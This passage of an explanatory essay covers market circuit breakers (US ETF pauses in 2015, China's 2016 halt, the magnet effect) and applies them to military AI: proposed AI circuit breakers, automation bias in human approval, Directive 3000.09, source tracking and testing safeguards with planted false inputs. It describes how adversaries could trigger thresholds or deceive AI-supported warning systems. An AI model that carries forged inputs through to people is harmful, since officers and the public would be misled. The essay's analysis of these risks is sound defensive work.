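Many of the pauses interrupted the recovery. BlackRock's *US Equity Market Structure* (2015) counted 773 pauses after prices rose and 505 after they fell. BlackRock sells exchange-traded funds and had reason to blame the trading rules, but its figures add up to the total of 1,278. When a paused fund reopened, a limit on the auction price could also keep it from returning to its proper value. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported that these limits slowed the rebound. Félez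 Viñas and Hagströmer's *Call Auction Volatility Extensions* similarly found that a price limit on the opening auction moved volatility into later trading.

The most suggestive evidence comes from three funds tracking the S&P 500. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compared the gaps between their bids and asks that day with those on later days. For SPY and Vanguard's fund, the gap was about six times its usual size. The iShares fund had two trading pauses, and between them its gap rose to more than 250 times the average. The pauses may have driven traders away, but disorderly trading in the fund had caused the first one, so the comparison cannot show whether the pauses widened the gap. The analysts called their work exploratory.

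*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) found that the pauses were a response to real trouble. The 25% of funds with the largest surges in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the 25% with the smallest. The study explains which funds paused but doesn't measure whether pausing helped them.

The exchanges later changed the rules so that trading in a paused share cannot resume until its main exchange has held an auction. If the auction fails, the limits on the auction price widen gradually. The exchanges also stopped doubling the width of the bands for the first 15 minutes of the day. The narrowing of the bands at 9:45 had itself been triggering pauses and warnings, because prices that had been acceptable a moment earlier could fall outside the narrower bands. Over 21 per cent of all pauses and 15-second warnings had come in the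 five minutes after the change.

A separate rule stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent. It did not take effect on 24 August, although SPY had fallen further. The SEC summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* explains that the published index was down by only 5.2 per cent, because it still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York. A safeguard also depends on data, and an adversary who can delay or falsify that data may be able to stop it from working.

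### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market at the start of January 2016. If an index of 300 large companies rose or fell by 5 per cent, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and at 7 per cent it stopped for the day. Prices reached both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, note that the second limit came seven minutes after the first halt ended. On 7 January the session lasted 30 minutes, including the 15-minute halt.

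The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Its spokesman said the rule was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) reported that share prices in Shanghai had fallen 12 per cent since the end of December.

Chen and colleagues explain how the prospect of a trading halt can push the price towards the threshold that triggers it, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose an optimistic investor has borrowed money to buy shares. The investor can normally sell some if prices fall, but not during a halt. As the price nears the threshold, the investor sells early to avoid being stuck with the debt. More pessimistic buyers take the shares at a lower price, which brings the market closer to the threshold and gives the next investor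 more reason to sell.

In their model, a market that closes stays closed until the end of the period. This resembles China's second limit more than a 15-minute pause, so the model may exaggerate the effect of shorter halts. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), also tests the theory on real prices. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that they used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility rose faster as the market approached a threshold. That fits the theory, although a market near a threshold has just fallen a long way and may be volatile for that reason alone.

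The Chinese evidence is mixed. Kim, Suardi and Zhao concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts delayed the discovery of a new price and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that reached their own upper price limits during the collapse. On one measure, the attraction of those limits increased sixfold as the market index came within 3 per cent of the circuit breaker. But *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the 5 and 7 per cent thresholds. With only two days of halts, it is hard to distinguish investors who rushed to sell before the market closed from those who would have sold anyway.

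The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997. A 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index halted trading for half an hour. Twenty-four minutes after trading resumed, the index reached the next limit and the market closed early. Prices stabilised the next day, and regulators later set the thresholds much further apart.

### A threshold is also a target

Nobody has shown that an adversary caused the halts of 1997, 2015 or 2016. But an adversary can work out from a published threshold how large a disturbance is needed, and it may be quite small if the market has already fallen that day. The hacked tweet of 2013 lowered the S&P 500 by 0.93 per cent, far too little to halt trading by itself. If the index had already lost 6.2 per cent that day, the same tweet would have taken it past 7 per cent and halted trading on every US stock exchange for 15 minutes. If the magnet effect is real,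 other people's selling would cause part of the fall needed to reach the threshold.

*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) comes closest to testing a false trigger. It simulates a market disturbed by mistaken orders and finds that, for single shares, price limits and trading halts contain the fall about equally well when their settings match. But it warns that a halt based on a whole index can cause a sharp fall, because traders hurry to sell before it begins.

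An exchange could keep its thresholds secret or vary them at random. Investors then wouldn't know exactly when to rush to trade before a halt, but an adversary could still learn the approximate level from past halts. Chen would prefer regulators to look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working, such as a lack of buyers, rather than rely on price alone. This would make it harder to close a healthy market with a false headline, though someone who can place fake orders can also fake some signs of disorder.

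Armies have considered adopting circuit breakers like those used by stock exchanges. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes a treaty that would require all military AI to contain one. If the number of combatants, the area of fighting or the variety of weapons grew too quickly, autonomous weapons on every side would pause or reduce their attacks, while surveillance continued.

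The proposal acknowledges that no central authority could operate such a circuit breaker, and that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying below the threshold. An aggressor could also cross the threshold deliberately. It could seize an island in an hour, provoke enough fighting to trigger the pause, and dig in while the defender's weapons were inactive. A stock exchange can cancel mistaken trades after a halt, but nobody could make the invader return the island. The treaty would also need a way to verify that each side's software would stop.

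### What a human approver can do

Most rules for weapons rely on human approval. Approval helps when the person knows something the machine does not, as Petrov did in 1983. A person can also refuse to act, or limit how many decisions a system makes in an hour.

Human approval gives much less protection when the officer sees only the deceived system's output. If false and real warnings look identical on the screen, an officer who relies on the screen alone and rejects nine out of ten false warnings will also reject nine out of ten real ones. To tell them apart, the officer needs other evidence, such as the raw sensor data, a separate radar or a telephone call.

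Even people who can check an automated system against other evidence may ignore that evidence. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Those without an automated aid noticed 97 per cent of the important events, while those with an aid that was usually right noticed only 59 per cent of the events it missed. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, the students using it followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although they had been told that the instruments contradicting it were always correct. The students had little at stake, so the exact rates may not apply to officers.

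*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a task closer to air defence, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. Brief training might therefore increase over-reliance if it teaches officers what a system can do but not how it fails.

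Short deadlines also weaken human approval as a safeguard. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes a commander who learns from an AI system that Russian tanks are crossing into NATO territory, and who has only minutes to choose from the system's list of responses. The commander has no time to verify the report, so their approval is a formality, although it still identifies someone to hold responsible.

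Human approval works better if officers can see the original evidence, have time to use it, and will not be punished for a reasonable refusal. Asking them for their own judgement before showing them the system's output also helps, but it takes longer and is hardly possible in the last minute before a missile arrives.

### The rules on human control

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden missile or drone attacks are exempt from this review,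 although they have the least time to check whether an input is false.

The directive also requires tests against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, so it formally covers deliberate deception. How well this works depends on the tests, which are mostly secret. Because the directive is Pentagon policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

For nuclear weapons, the most important statement came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru. Both governments said afterwards that the leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement includes no means of verification, and it covers only the final decision. A president could therefore comply with it while relying entirely on an AI system's report of an attack.

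On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News described the outcome as an agreement to set up a channel. The channel will be most useful if officials can reach someone with authority within minutes and have practised doing so. The announcement does not show that they can.

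### Tracing reports and testing with known falsehoods

Source tracking attaches a record of where each claim came from and keeps it attached when software summarises or copies the claim. This could have revealed the chatbot's role in the report about the Chinese ship. It would also show an officer with three summaries of one intercepted message that all three came from the same source. Eurasia Review argues that a report that has lost this record should not automatically be accepted as verified intelligence.

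Software can check the record quickly, although a person may need hours to trace a claim back to the original. Digital signatures can make it difficult to alter the record unnoticed. But the record shows only where a claim came from, so a claim from a forged cargo manifest would be accurately labeled as coming from that manifest. If an adversary planted two forgeries in different places, the record would show two sources. Language models can also attach the wrong source to a sentence, so somebody has to check a sample of the links between sentences and sources.

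An organisation can test its safeguards by inserting inputs it knows are false. Eurasia Review suggests removing the label from an exercise report, adding contradictory reports, replaying an old briefing, and sending a simulated order towards a protected system. The testers would record what the system blocked, what reached a person, and whether other software carried on after the first AI agent stopped. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage, which also keeps staff alert when real weapons are rare.

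Catching all 60 false inputs in a test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a system that misses one in 20 still has about a 5 per cent chance of doing so. An adversary will also look for a deception the testers did not think of.

The tests can be dangerous too, as in 1979, when a simulated attack set off a US missile alarm. A test therefore needs a way to block real actions that still works if the label being tested fails. Eurasia Review recommends that exercise software have no permission to issue real orders, and that any exception expire at a fixed time.

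### Whether slower systems are safer

Most of these checks take time, so a government must decide how long it can safely wait. In *Assessing the Dangers*, Klare (2023) favours slowing the military use of AI until people understand its risks better, because fast systems may fail unpredictably and cause uncontrolled escalation. Even some enthusiasts for military AI make an exception for nuclear weapons. In 2019, Jack Shanahan, the general leading the Pentagon's AI centre, told Klare that nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to use AI.

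The opposing argument is that an enemy will exploit a slow defence. If a battery always waits two minutes before firing, the enemy will try to attack from less than two minutes away. Klare also quotes a US government commission's warning that American forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade if they did not adopt AI faster. But a force can adopt AI quickly and still require careful checks before firing.

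The choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a warning is real, W the extra loss from waiting if it is, and F the loss from acting if it is false. On average, waiting is better when

pW < (1 − p)F.

If a warning is as likely to be true as false, waiting is better whenever acting on a false alarm would do more harm than responding late to a true warning. If the warning is 91 per cent likely to be true, waiting is better only if acting on a false alarm would do more than about ten times as much harm as responding late. An adversary can push the defender towards acting by forging evidence that makes a warning seem more likely to be true than it is.

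For an air-defence battery with a missile overhead, W can be the lives of the crew, who may not be able to wait long. For a nuclear power, F is enormous, and W depends on how many of its weapons would survive an attack. Submarines at sea and mobile missiles keep W low, because the government can still retaliate after checking the warning. They also give an enemy less reason to attack during the delay, since a first strike could not prevent retaliation.
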